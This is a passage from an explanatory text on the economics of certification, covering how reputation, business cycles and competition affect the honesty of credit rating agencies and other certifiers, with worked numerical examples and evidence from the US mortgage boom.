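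The main risk is that clients will order fewer tests. A client who knows no more than users do cannot expect a test to raise its price on average, because good and bad results balance out. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* finds that such a client would refuse to pay for any test if users could see whether it had been tested. Ali and colleagues cite a similar result by Matthews and Postlewaite, in which sellers take the test if disclosure is voluntary but not if it is compulsory.

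How much testing would fall depends on why clients order tests. In the competitive example above, compulsory publication lowers the share of clients with a rating from 78% to 75%, and the share with a published rating hardly changes. In Cole and Cooley's model, issuers may still order tests under compulsory disclosure if the results help investors choose bonds that suit their appetite for risk, because issuers can then earn a higher average price. A regulator could prevent the fall in testing by making tests compulsory too.

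Making rejections public can also change where sellers apply. Farhi and colleagues studied sellers who can try a demanding certifier and, if it rejects them, go to an easier one. Sellers have less to lose by trying the demanding certifier first when rejections are secret, and its decisions then separate excellent products from acceptable ones. Public rejections lead more sellers to go straight to the easier certifier, so excellent and acceptable products end up with the same certificate. Sellers as a group benefit from a rule that makes rejections public, but buyers learn less about quality. Publicity may also harm a seller who was merely slow to apply, if buyers mistake the delay for an earlier rejection.

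A veto may even help keep the certifier honest. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues suggest that clients who can hide a bad result have less reason to bribe the certifier to change it. In the example with half of clients tested, a client of quality 0.1 who must publish would gain 0.5 from a false score of 0.6. With a veto, it could sell for 0.41 by staying silent, so the false score would add only 0.19. The veto therefore lowers the gain from lying in the basic reputation condition, although users get no report instead of a false one.

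Some secrecy also has a legitimate purpose. Dye distinguished news that affects only a firm's share price from proprietary information, whose release could change the firm's future earnings. A test report may reveal a design to competitors or a weakness to thieves. US companies often redact contracts they must file with the securities regulator, and Smith cites research attributing this to the cost of revealing proprietary information.

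When publication has a cost of this kind, users cannot infer that a silent client has the lowest quality, even if they know that every client took the test. Suppose quality is evenly distributed between 0 and 1, buyers pay the expected quality, and publishing any result costs the client 0.1. A client with quality T is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when T − 0.1 = T/2, so T = 0.2. Clients below this cut-off, the bottom fifth, stay silent and sell for 0.1, their average quality. A monopolist may also hide good news, such as strong demand, to avoid attracting competitors.

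A client with a bad result can claim that it is protecting a trade secret, and users may be unable to tell whether this is true. Marked redactions reduce the problem if the certifier keeps control of the overall grade. A grade usually reveals less about a product's design than the test data behind it, so the client has a weaker case for withholding it. If the certifier also states what kind of material it removed and whether the removal affects the grade, users can judge how much the missing material matters without seeing the secret.

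## When reputation keeps a certifier honest, and why it weakens in booms

Most models of disclosure and ownership assume that the certifier is honest. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) examined what it takes to keep a certifier honest when clients will pay for a false certificate. The payment can take the form of lucrative extra business, which the auditor Arthur Andersen allegedly received for passing the false accounts of the energy company Enron. A certifier can also profit by skimping on the work. In January 2002 the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease, mainly to cut its costs.

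### How much an honest certifier has to earn

Strausz's model starts from the earlier example of full disclosure, in which sellers with quality above 2f pay the fee f and untested goods sell for f. Strausz adds a new seller in each period and lets the certifier offer a certificate of perfect quality in return for a bribe before it tests anything. A perfect certificate raises a good's price from f to 1, so a seller who would otherwise go untested will pay a bribe of up to 1 − f. Buyers learn the true quality when they use the good, and they never again believe a certifier that has lied.

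If tests cost nothing, an honest certifier earns f(1 − 2f) per period on average. Detection is certain, so the basic reputation condition becomes

1 − f ≤ δf(1 − 2f)/(1 − δ).

The table shows how patient a certifier has to be, as measured by δ, to refuse the bribe at different fees.

| Fee | Honest profit per period | Largest bribe | Lowest δ that keeps it honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.955 |
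| 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.90 | 0.918 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| 0.29 | 0.122 | 0.71 | 0.854 |
| 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.60 | 0.882 |

A low fee weakens honesty because it leaves the certifier little future profit to lose and because it lowers the price of untested goods, which makes a false certificate worth more. The second effect explains why a monopolist earns the most at a fee of 0.25 but can resist bribes at a slightly lower δ if it charges 0.29, a result that Strausz calls counterintuitive. Raising the fee a little above 0.25 barely reduces profit but cuts the largest bribe that a seller will offer. In this example, however, a certifier needs a fee above the monopoly level only if its δ is between 0.854 and 0.857, and the danger of low fees matters much more in practice.

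The threshold also depends on the costs of testing and bribery. If each test costs the certifier 0.1, its most profitable fee is 0.30, and it needs a δ of at least 0.897 to stay honest at that fee. If bribes are hard to deliver, so that the certifier gains only half of what the briber pays, the threshold at a fee of 0.25 falls from 0.857 to 0.75.

For the same reason, a monopoly certifier is easier to keep honest. At a δ of 0.9, a single certifier can stay honest at any fee between about 0.13 and 0.42. If two certifiers share the clients equally, each has half as much future profit to lose but can still collect a full bribe from its current client, and no fee keeps either of them honest. Strausz concludes that price competition will push the fee down to the lowest level that keeps a certifier honest, here about 0.13, and leave one certifier with the whole market.

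Certification markets are highly concentrated, as Strausz notes, but this is weak support for the theory because regulation can also concentrate a market. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2010) cites Lawrence White's argument that US rules increased the market power of the three largest rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, by giving them a special status.

Concentration also explains why sellers hire a certifier when they could build their own reputations. Suppose ten producers take turns selling, so each sells once every ten periods. A producer that lies today risks only distant profits, so its own word is credible only if δ is at least 0.96. A certifier that serves all ten risks losing their combined business but can sell a false certificate to only one at a time, so it can stay honest at a δ of 0.854.

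Evidence from eBay is consistent with the idea that a given reputation keeps a seller honest only when the temptation to lie is limited. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, studied 960,029 listings for Pokémon cards, whose value depends on their condition. Sellers described the condition themselves in 33% of listings, paid an independent grader in 4%, and made no claim in the rest. In Kido and Ohtsubo's model, a false description damages the seller's reputation, so buyers can fully trust a seller's own description only up to a certain card value, which rises with the seller's reputation. As the model predicts, sellers were more likely to use a grader for valuable cards, and those with better reputations switched to graders at higher card values. The study examines the honesty of sellers and assumes that graders are honest.

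The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting in the United States after the Enron scandal. Strausz concluded that this may weaken auditors' honesty if they stay honest to protect future income, because it takes away part of that income. But consulting work can also serve as a bribe, as it allegedly did at Andersen. Consulting income supports honesty only if the auditor would lose it for lying, and it has the opposite effect if the client can withdraw it in response to an unfavorable audit.

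*Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) shows that a certifier with little profit to lose can make bribery less attractive by issuing less precise certificates, which narrow the gap in value between a good certificate and a poor one. When the certifier's discount factor δ is intermediate, only imprecise certificates can be honest. Banning coarse grades could therefore destroy the market for certificates in an industry where certifiers earn little.

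### Why rare or ambiguous failures weaken the threat

Strausz assumes that buyers always find out when a certifier lies. Suppose instead that they catch only some lies. With a fee of 0.25 and a δ of 0.9, a certifier that is caught loses future profit worth 1.125, while a bribe can bring in up to 0.75. It therefore stays honest only if buyers catch at least two-thirds of lies.

Credit ratings are unlikely to reach that level. Weak borrowers often repay, especially when the economy is strong, and investors then never learn that the rating was too high. A default does not prove dishonesty either, because sound borrowers sometimes fail. *Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?* (Mariano, 2008) describes a model by Bénabou and Laroque in which a dishonest adviser can mislead people without losing all credibility by passing off false predictions as honest mistakes.

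In the model in Elamin's *Believe Only What You See* (2012), a rating agency never reveals what it knows if investors cannot verify its ratings, however long the relationship lasts. If investors can verify ratings some of the time, reputation can support full honesty. Elamin uses this result to explain why credit ratings worked better for ordinary bonds than for structured products, which are securities built by pooling loans and dividing the income into slices of differing risk.

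However, investors may not have to wait for a default to spot a bad rating. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) shows that trading in credit risk can discipline an agency, because informative prices make rating errors easier to see. This helps most where many well-informed investors trade, and doesn't help with securities that nobody trades.

Detection can also distort ratings when nobody offers a bribe. In Mariano's model, an agency wants to hide its mistakes. Investors fund a project that gets a good rating and later see whether the agency was right, but a project that gets a bad rating receives no funding, so nobody can check. To protect its reputation, a monopoly agency therefore sometimes gives a bad rating to a project that all its evidence suggests is good.

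### How a good reputation can make lying pay

Users in Strausz's model either trust the certifier or do not, whereas in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) trust comes in degrees and depends on the certifier's record. The paper's model is one of a group that, as Pollrich and Wagner explain, allow for two types of certifier, one that always tells the truth and one that lies when lying is profitable. Users cannot see which type they face, so they judge from results.

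In a simplified example, users judge whether a certifier is honest by whether the products it certifies fail. Half of all products are bad, and one bad product in ten eventually fails. Good products never fail. An honest certifier passes only good products. Users expect a dishonest one to pass everything, so they expect one in twenty of its certified products to fail. If users start with 50% confidence that the certifier is honest, 20 certified products without a failure raise their confidence to 74%, and 50 raise it to 93%. A single failure reduces their confidence to zero. If half of all bad products failed, users would learn much faster, and ten certified products without a failure would raise their confidence to 95%.

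Trust affects what a certifier can charge. Suppose a new certifier receives 2 for each product it passes, a trusted one receives 10, and neither receives anything for products it rejects. Mathis and colleagues likewise assume that an agency earns nothing from a bad rating, because the security is then never issued. For simplicity, suppose also that the certifier examines one product per period, becomes trusted after one period without a failure, and closes after any failure. With a δ of 0.9, a trusted certifier that passes everything can expect income worth about 69 in total. Passing one bad product has a one-in-ten chance of losing it this income, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 × 69, or about 6.2.

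A new certifier therefore rejects bad products, because passing one brings in only 2. Once users trust it, passing one brings in 10, so it passes them all even though its reputation is still worth protecting.

Income from other work can prevent this. Suppose the certifier also earns 10 per period from simple products that are easy to rate honestly, and would lose this business too after a scandal. An honest certifier's future is then worth 150, and the expected loss from passing one bad product rises to 13.5, so the certifier stays honest even when users trust it fully. In this example, simple products must supply at least 55% of an honest certifier's income for this to hold. Mathis and colleagues similarly find that reputation disciplines an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than complex products. If complex products become a major source of income,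 there is always some probability that the agency is too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough.

A rating agency's income from other business helps keep its ratings honest only if a scandal would put that income at risk. If companies kept buying its corporate bond ratings after its mortgage ratings had failed, the fees from those companies would give the agency no incentive to rate mortgages honestly.

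The example simplifies how trust grows. If users knew that every new certifier told the truth, they would learn nothing about a certifier's type from an early record without failures, and would have no reason to trust it more. A dishonest certifier would then gain nothing by holding back from lying. Trust can grow only if users think that a dishonest certifier might already be lying, which helps explain why the agency in Mathis and colleagues' model sometimes lies even before it has a strong reputation.

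The whole cycle runs as follows:

1. The certifier has little trust and can charge little. It rejects most bad products, because a failure would cost it the chance of higher income later.
2. Its certified products perform well, so users trust it more and its certificates become more valuable.
3. The fee for passing a bad product eventually exceeds the expected loss from a failure, and the certifier starts to pass everything.
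4. Most of the bad products survive for a while, and users continue to trust the certifier.
5. Enough products fail to destroy that trust. Fees collapse, and the certifier closes or has to start again.

A restart is possible if good products sometimes fail too, because a failure then lowers trust without destroying it. If 2% of good products fail in the example, one failure reduces users' confidence from 90% to 75%, a second to 50% and a third to 25%. At some point the certifier's fees are low enough that honesty is profitable again. But because a failure doesn't prove that the certifier lied, each lie is also less risky for it.

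As evidence, Mathis and colleagues point to subprime mortgage-backed securities, structured products made from home loans to risky borrowers. They report that, other things equal, the three main agencies gave a growing share of these securities the highest grade, AAA, over eight years. This rise fits the inflation phase, but it does not show that growing trust caused the inflation, or how long a reputation cycle lasts.

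Certifiers that clients don't hire directly can face the same temptation. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models an online marketplace that publishes sellers' reputations and earns commission on their sales, so inflated reputations can bring it more commission.

### How a boom changes the certifier's incentives

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro explain lax ratings without relying on a change in trust. In their model, a rating agency decides how much to spend on analysts, and weaker analysts miss more bad investments. The agency does not take bribes or choose to lie. It receives a fee F when it gives a good rating and nothing when it gives a bad one. Investors abandon it permanently if an investment it rated good defaults.

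Catching one more bad investment costs the agency the fee F. It also removes the risk that the investment will default and end the agency's business. If a bad investment defaults with probability p and the agency's future is worth V, the net benefit is

δpV − F.

A boom reduces the agency's effort in four ways. Fees are higher, so the agency forgoes more income with each rejection. Bad investments are less likely to default, so mistakes are less likely to be discovered. A larger share of investments are good, so a skilled analyst has fewer bad ones to find. Good analysts cost more, because banks and other employers compete for them. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro quote an S&P employee who complained of severe understaffing in October 2006, and a press report that banks offered million-dollar pay packages to rating analysts at the height of the mortgage boom.

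Solving the model with simple numbers shows that these effects are strongest when a boom is temporary. Half of all investments are bad, δ is 0.95, and the share of bad investments that the agency catches is the square root of its spending per rating. Except where the table lists other values, the fee is 3 and half of all bad investments default. In the first two rows, each period is equally likely to be a boom or a recession, whatever came before. The table gives the share of bad investments that receive a good rating.

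| | Boom | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of 3.5 in booms and 2.5 in recessions | 43% | 18% |
| Default rate of 45% in booms and 55% in recessions | 44% | 15% |
| Fee stays at 3.5 for ever, or at 2.5 for ever | 8% | 48% |

A temporary rise in the fee makes the agency careless, but a permanent rise of the same size makes it careful. Both increase the reward for a good rating today, but only the permanent rise also increases the income the agency would lose after a default. The effect of a permanent rise could reverse with different numbers, and Bar-Isaac and Shapiro prove no general rule for it. For temporary changes, they prove that accuracy is always lower in booms.

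Real booms fall between these extremes, because one good year often follows another. If booms last longer, the agency spends more on accuracy in both booms and recessions, since it expects more years of high income to protect. Longer recessions have the opposite effect. Accuracy suffers most when the agency expects a boom to end soon. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro call this milking a reputation, and contrast it with recessions, when an agency builds up its reputation for the next boom.

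A boom may lack some of the four features. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro note that a boom might attract worse borrowers, which would lower the share of good investments and give the agency more reason to pay for good analysts. The average loan became riskier during the mortgage boom, so the model predicts lax ratings in that case only if higher fees, fewer visible defaults and more expensive analysts outweighed the effect of worse borrowers.

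### Separating the effect of trust from the effect of the economy

Trust and the share of income from complex products drive the cycle in Mathis and colleagues' model. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, trust stays constant until a default destroys it, and the state of the economy determines how careful the agency is. Both models predict lax ratings when fees from complex securities surge, so we cannot tell which is right from a fall in standards during a boom. In both models, a better economic forecast should also make agencies more careful today, because they have more future income to lose.

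The best test would compare agencies with different records in the same market at the same time. If trust causes leniency, the most trusted agency should be the most lenient, but if the economy causes it, agencies that face similar fees and labour costs should become lenient together. A scandal during a boom would also test the trust explanation, which predicts that an agency that lost some trust but stayed in business should become stricter even while fees remained high.

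Analysts' departures can also help distinguish deliberate rating inflation from errors caused by losing staff. If higher pay at banks suddenly drew away many rating analysts for reasons unrelated to the securities they rate, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model predicts that ratings would become less accurate, with errors concentrated where the agency lost staff. Deliberate inflation doesn't require an agency to lose any analysts.

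The explanations are hard to tell apart in the years before the 2008 crisis, because fees, the demand for analysts and the share of income from complex securities all rose over much the same period. Moody's tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006 as its business in structured products grew.

### Evidence on standards in booms

The most detailed evidence comes from the US mortgage market. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) uses data on 3,144 deals from 2001 to 2007, containing about 60,000 securities and 12.1 million loans. The sample covers nearly 90% of the deals in those years that were backed by subprime or "Alt-A" loans, the latter being another class of risky mortgage.

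Ashcraft and colleagues measured strictness by the size of the cushion beneath the highly rated part of a deal. If a deal contains $1 billion of mortgages and the agencies rate $850 million of its bonds AAA, the other 15% is the cushion, which absorbs losses first. Riskier loans need a larger cushion to justify the same rating, so the researchers estimated how large a cushion each deal should have had, given the risk of its loans and its other protections, and looked for changes over time.

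Rating standards rose from 2001 to 2004 and then fell significantly from the start of 2005 to mid-2007, when the number of new deals was at its peak. The average cushion beneath subprime deals hardly changed in the second period, although it should have grown because the loans became much riskier. Before the crisis, the agencies gave AAA ratings to between 80% and 95% of a typical deal. They later downgraded securities issued from 2005 onwards by an average of 3 to 10 steps, depending on the year of issue, on a scale of just over 20.

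The timing supports the idea that standards fall at the peak of a boom. It fits less well with a steady decline as an agency's structured business grows, because standards rose during the first years of that growth. It also does not fit easily with the eight-year rise in AAA ratings that Mathis and colleagues report, although the two papers measure strictness differently. A threshold effect could explain the delay, as in the simplified example above, where a certifier stays honest until complex products supply more than 45% of its income and then abruptly changes its behaviour.

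The rating agencies instead attribute the downgrades to a fall in house prices that they, like almost everyone else, did not foresee. They also say that they responded to the growing risk. A Moody's executive told the US Senate that the company had increased its loss forecasts and required cushions by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. A surprise fall in prices could explain much of the later damage, but it cannot by itself explain the drop in standards that Ashcraft and colleagues measured from information available when the deals were issued. That result, however, depends on how well their model captures the risk of the loans.

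They also found that deals with many loans to borrowers who had provided little proof of income did worse than their ratings implied, even compared with other risky deals. This has little to do with booms, since it was true of deals from every year in the sample, including those from before the boom and from years that the crisis hardly touched. Loans of this kind are hard to judge, so the finding fits the view that reputation works badly when users cannot easily recognise a mistake.

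Securities that repackaged slices of other deals show a similar pattern. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro report a study by Griffin and Tang (2009), who compared the share of each security that an agency's own model supported at AAA with the share that actually received that rating. The agencies usually adjusted the share upwards, and the adjustment grew from 6% in 2003 to 18.2% in 2007. Larger adjustments were followed by more downgrades, and the average adjustment added $12.58 million to a security's value. However, these figures describe a single boom in a new market, so they cannot show that ratings generally become lax when the economy is strong. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro found no direct evidence linking business cycles in general to the quality of ratings.

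The case is weaker for ordinary corporate bonds. Amato and Furfine (2004), cited by Ashcraft and colleagues, found that corporate ratings rise and fall with the business cycle, but that the pattern disappears after allowing for changes in companies' business and financial risks. On this evidence, companies get better ratings in good times because they are safer. The contrast with mortgage securities fits the idea that reputation works better for products with a long record of visible defaults. Corporate ratings also used a more settled method, which left less room for judgement.

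Some researchers argue that rating standards for corporate bonds have tightened over the decades, so that a company needs stronger finances than before to get the same rating. Studies in this debate include Alp's *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* (2013) and *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?* (2014) by Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo. Krystyniak and Staneva (2024) call the tightening a "myth". The disagreement is hard to settle because researchers must compare companies of equal risk in different decades. If companies have become riskier in ways their accounts do not show, an agency that keeps its standards constant will appear to have tightened them.

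Even if corporate rating standards did tighten, that would not settle whether standards weaken in booms. Standards could become stricter from one decade to the next and still loosen during the booms within each decade. An agency could also tighten its corporate ratings while relaxing its mortgage ratings, since the fees, the chance of detection and the supply of analysts differ between the two markets.

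## When competition among certifiers helps or harms honesty

Regulators have repeatedly tried to improve credit ratings by encouraging more firms to issue them. Lee and Schantl (2018), in *Financial Reporting and Credit Ratings*, cite a 2006 US law meant to increase the number of officially recognised agencies and a 2013 European Union reform that made entry easier. In Strausz's model, a monopoly certifier is easier to keep honest than two rivals, so such reforms could make ratings less honest. In other models, competition helps, and the evidence is mixed.

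### How a rival can break an empty certificate

In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri showed that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know. In the earlier example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a monopolist charges 1/2 for a certificate that reveals nothing. Suppose a rival offers exact scores for 0.1. A seller of quality 0.9 makes no profit with the monopolist's certificate, because the fee equals the price buyers pay, but would make 0.8 with the rival's.

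The monopolist loses the sellers with the best goods even if it charges nothing for its certificate. Its certified goods sell for 0.5, so any seller whose good is worth more than 0.6 does better by paying a rival 0.1 for an exact score. Once those sellers leave, the remaining goods are worth 0.3 on average, so sellers with goods worth more than 0.4 leave too. This continues until only goods worth 0.2 or less remain with the monopolist and four in five sellers have exact scores. If competition lowers the rival's fee to the cost of a test, which is zero here, only the seller of a worthless good has no reason to switch.

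This argument assumes that certifiers announce a disclosure rule and keep to it, and that users understand what each certificate means. Lee and Schantl point out that it also assumes the client buys before learning the result, so the client can choose between certifiers but not between results. Under these conditions, a certifier attracts good clients by informing users, but if the conditions fail, it may attract more clients by being lenient.

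### When some investors trust every rating

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, studied raters that can lie, clients that can reject a rating they dislike, and investors who may be trusting. A simplified version with one rater shows when it will inflate:

1. A security is equally likely to be good or bad. Good securities are worth 100. Bad ones default half the time and are worth 50 on average.
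2. The rater announces a fee and then receives a private signal of the security's quality, which is right nine times in ten.
3. It offers the client a rating, and the client pays only if it wants to publish it. Nobody pays for a bad rating.
4. If the rater gives a good rating against its own signal and the security defaults, it loses future business worth 20.

An unrated security of average quality is worth 75, and an honest good rating raises its value to 95. If the rater gives every security a good rating, alert investors will ignore the rating and still pay 75, but trusting investors will pay 95. If trusting investors buy a share α of the security, the rating is worth 20α to the client, so the rater can charge that much.

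When the signal is bad, there is a 90% chance that the security is bad, and a bad security has a 50% chance of defaulting. A false rating therefore has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.5 × 20, or 9. The rater inflates if 20α is more than 9, that is, if trusting investors buy more than 45% of the security. If they buy less, the rater does better to charge 9 or less, a fee low enough for alert investors to believe the rating is honest.

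More generally, let v be the increase in price that a believed rating brings, e the accuracy of the signal, p the chance that a bad security defaults, and ρ the reputation cost. The rater inflates when

αv > epρ.

Raters are more likely to inflate ratings in booms, according to Bolton and colleagues, because more investors accept ratings uncritically or because raters worry less about losing their reputation. Suppose a boom raises the share of trusting investors from 30% to 40% and lowers the reputation cost from 20 to 15. A false rating then earns 8 and has an expected cost of 6.75, so the rater inflates. Neither change alone would be enough, nor would a lower default rate. Fewer defaults make false ratings harder to detect, but they also narrow the gap in value between good and bad securities, so clients will pay less for a good rating.

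### Why two raters can mislead more than one

A second rater lets clients shop for ratings, publishing the good ones and hiding the bad ones, even if no rater lowers its standards. If the raters in the example are honest and make independent errors, a bad security's chance of getting at least one good rating is 10% with one rater, 19% with two, and 41% with five.

An alert investor who knows there are two raters, and sees only one good rating, infers that the other was bad. The two signals cancel out, so this investor pays 75. A trusting investor takes the published rating at face value and pays 95. If the client had to publish both ratings, a second opinion would help even a trusting investor who insisted on two good ones, because only 1% of bad securities would get them. However, 19% of good securities would not get them either.

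Issuers gain most from shopping for ratings when raters often disagree. If each rater's signal were independent and right only 70% of the time, adding a second rater would raise a bad security's chance of getting at least one good rating from 30% to 51%. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) reviews a model by Skreta and Veldkamp that predicts more shopping for complex securities because raters disagree more about them. It also describes a 2010 case in which Redwood Trust, a property investment firm, approached two agencies about a new mortgage bond. S&P expressed reservations about parts of the deal. Redwood chose Moody's and sold more than $200 million of bonds with Moody's top rating.

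Ratings shopping can do harm even when every investor is alert to it. Bae, Driss and Roberts describe a model by Sangiorgi and Spatt in which uncertainty about whether a client is hiding other ratings leads to inefficient investment.

### How rivalry changes the value of a reputation

Bolton and colleagues' model treats the cost of losing a reputation as fixed, but competition can change it. In *Credit rating and competition*, Camanho, Deb and Liu (2022) studied agencies that weigh the income from an inflated rating against future income from a good reputation. They found that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings when it has one competitor than when it has none. As in Strausz's model, an agency that shares the market has less future income to protect.

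Competition can also encourage honesty, because users can punish a certifier more easily if they have somewhere else to go. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite a model by Hörner in which losing a reputation is a real threat only if customers have a choice. In the earlier example of the basic reputation condition, a certifier that earned 10 per period and would lose all its business had an expected loss of 45 from lying. A monopolist whose clients have no alternative might keep 60% of its profit after a scandal, which would reduce its expected loss to 18. If two certifiers split the market, each would earn only 5 per period but could lose all of it to the other, so its expected loss would be 22.5, more than the monopolist's.

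In this example, competition makes lying less attractive if a monopolist would keep more than half its profit after a scandal. That assumes competition doesn't reduce fees. If lower fees cut each rival's profit from 5 to 4, its expected loss also falls to 18, and competition no longer helps.

Camanho and colleagues also found that an entrant with a good reputation increases welfare, measured by the net income of the projects that receive good ratings, while an entrant with a poor reputation reduces it. Making entry easier could therefore do harm if it mostly admits agencies that investors have little reason to trust. A similar concern has arisen over private credit (loans made outside banks and public bond markets). Gilmore (2025), in *Insurers and private credit*, reports criticism that a growing number of smaller agencies may be understating the risk of these loans, which insurers have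 been buying in larger amounts.

Competition can distort ratings even when agencies care only about their reputation for accuracy. In Mariano's *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry* (2012), a poorly informed agency that rivals could replace sometimes contradicts what everyone believes, because a surprising rating that turns out to be right makes it look well informed. It may also give a project a good rating to keep a rival out, since a bad rating could lead the client to seek a second opinion, which would give the rival a chance to prove itself.

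Lower fees can also make clients less honest. In Lee and Schantl's model, a company publishes a financial report before it buys a rating. A monopoly agency sets its fee so high that the company gains nothing from a good rating. Competing agencies charge less, so the company keeps more profit if it can raise money and has more reason to falsify its report.

### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn tested the effect of competition on corporate bond ratings, using the growth of Fitch as a challenger to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely between industries. In real estate, its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while in one part of the transport industry it rose only from 12% to 15%. Becker and Milbourn compared how the older agencies' ratings changed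 in industries where Fitch grew quickly and slowly, and found that quality fell by three measures as Fitch's share rose:

- **Ratings were higher.** When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points larger, the average rating was higher by the equivalent of one step for every fifth company. After the researchers allowed for each company's finances and its usual rating, the effect was one step for every ninth company, and the evidence was statistically weaker.
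- **Ratings matched bond prices less closely.** The link between a bond's rating and the interest rate investors demanded was about a third weaker when Fitch's share was high than when it was low.
- **Ratings predicted defaults less well.** When Fitch's share was 13%, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer "investment grade". When Fitch's share was 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

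Rating shopping is unlikely to explain these results. Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so issuers cannot hide a bad rating by either agency. The bonds that Fitch rated also tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two agencies, which is the opposite of the pattern across industries.

The main doubt is whether something else raised both Fitch's share and the ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster in industries with rising debt or profits, or where company accounts were worse at predicting default. They also predicted Fitch's growth from its share in 1995 alone, so that later events in an industry could not influence the prediction. This gave even larger effects, but because they were inconsistent, Becker and Milbourn advised against relying on their size.

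Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Becker and Milbourn's result and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. They concluded that competition does not lead to ratings inflation. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for industry differences that stay the same over time, so the doubt is mainly about whether differences that change over time explain their result.

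An industry trend that raised ratings would not by itself explain why they became worse at predicting default, but the evidence that they did rests on only 186 defaults. The two studies leave the effect of Fitch's growth uncertain, and even Becker and Milbourn's main estimates are small compared with the inflation of mortgage ratings before 2008.

Later studies also give mixed results. Research by Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and colleagues on companies in many countries, described in HKUST's *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (2023), found that global agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share. They gave lower ones after the smaller agency DBRS gained share, although DBRS itself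 seems to have been relatively lenient. The effect of competition may therefore depend on which agencies compete as well as how many.

### Entrants that had to be stricter

A.M. Best was the only agency rating insurance companies until S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, argue that a monopolist puts clients of different quality into the same grade, which gives an entrant an opening. If a grade covers quality from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, users will value every insurer in it at about 0.7. An insurer of quality 0.78 would benefit from a second rating that separates it from the weaker members of its grade.

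The evidence fits this account. S&P set higher standards than A.M. Best for a similar rating, and the insurers that sought a second rating were better than average for their A.M. Best grade. These insurers had little use for lenient ratings, because they already had a good rating and wanted to show they deserved a better one. This resembles Lizzeri's argument, in which a rival attracts the best clients by revealing more. Becker and Milbourn caution that the result depends on a particular model of what each insurer's rating should have been.

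An entrant can also improve ratings if investors pay it. Bae, Driss and Roberts describe a study by Xia (2014) of the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which charges investors instead of issuers. After Egan-Jones began rating an issuer, S&P's ratings of that issuer fell and responded more to market measures of risk. S&P's rating changes also affected market prices more. Egan-Jones did not need to please issuers, and its ratings gave investors something to compare with S&P's.

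A rating can also be valuable to issuers because it satisfies a rule, even if it tells investors nothing new. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012), whose work Bae, Driss and Roberts also review, found that adding a Fitch rating to a corporate bond generally did not reduce its interest rate. The exception was when Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether the bond was investment grade and Fitch's rating settled the matter in the issuer's favour, which lowered the rate by about 0.4 percentage points. Many institutions face limits or higher capital requirements when they hold bonds below investment grade.

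### Garages that compete to pass cars

Competition can make certifiers more lenient when a certificate serves only to satisfy a rule, as with vehicle emissions tests. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages also used leniency to attract business.

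Unlike S&P when it entered insurance ratings, these garages had an incentive to be lenient. An insurer can benefit from a strict agency because it wants a rating that policyholders will believe, whereas a driver needs only a valid certificate. Limits on test prices also made it harder for garages to compete on price, which left leniency as one of the main ways to win customers.

Corporate bond ratings fall between these two cases, because many investors can check them against market prices but issuers pay for most of them. The table lists the conditions under which competition is more likely to help or harm honesty.

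| Condition | Competition is more likely to help if | Competition is more likely to harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the certifier | Users choose and pay, as with Egan-Jones | Clients choose and want leniency, as at New York garages |
| Whether all results are public | Users see every result | Clients can publish only the best one |
| How alert users are | Users notice missing results and compare certifiers' standards | Users take any certificate at face value, or a rule requires them to accept it |
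| How soon errors show | Users can soon trace errors to a certifier and switch to another | Errors appear years after the certifier has earned its fee |
| What an entrant must prove | Its certificate must tell users something new, as S&P's did for insurers | Its certificate only has to satisfy a rule |

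## Large clients who choose, pay and return

The New York garages in the previous section won customers by being lenient, which works only if customers know which garages are lenient. If users of the certificate also know, they stop believing it. Leniency is therefore most profitable when clients know about it and users don't.

In *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, Frenkel (2015) describes a rating agency that wants investors to see it as credible and issuers to see it as lenient, which he calls a double reputation. In a market with few issuers, the agency may inflate ratings to achieve both.

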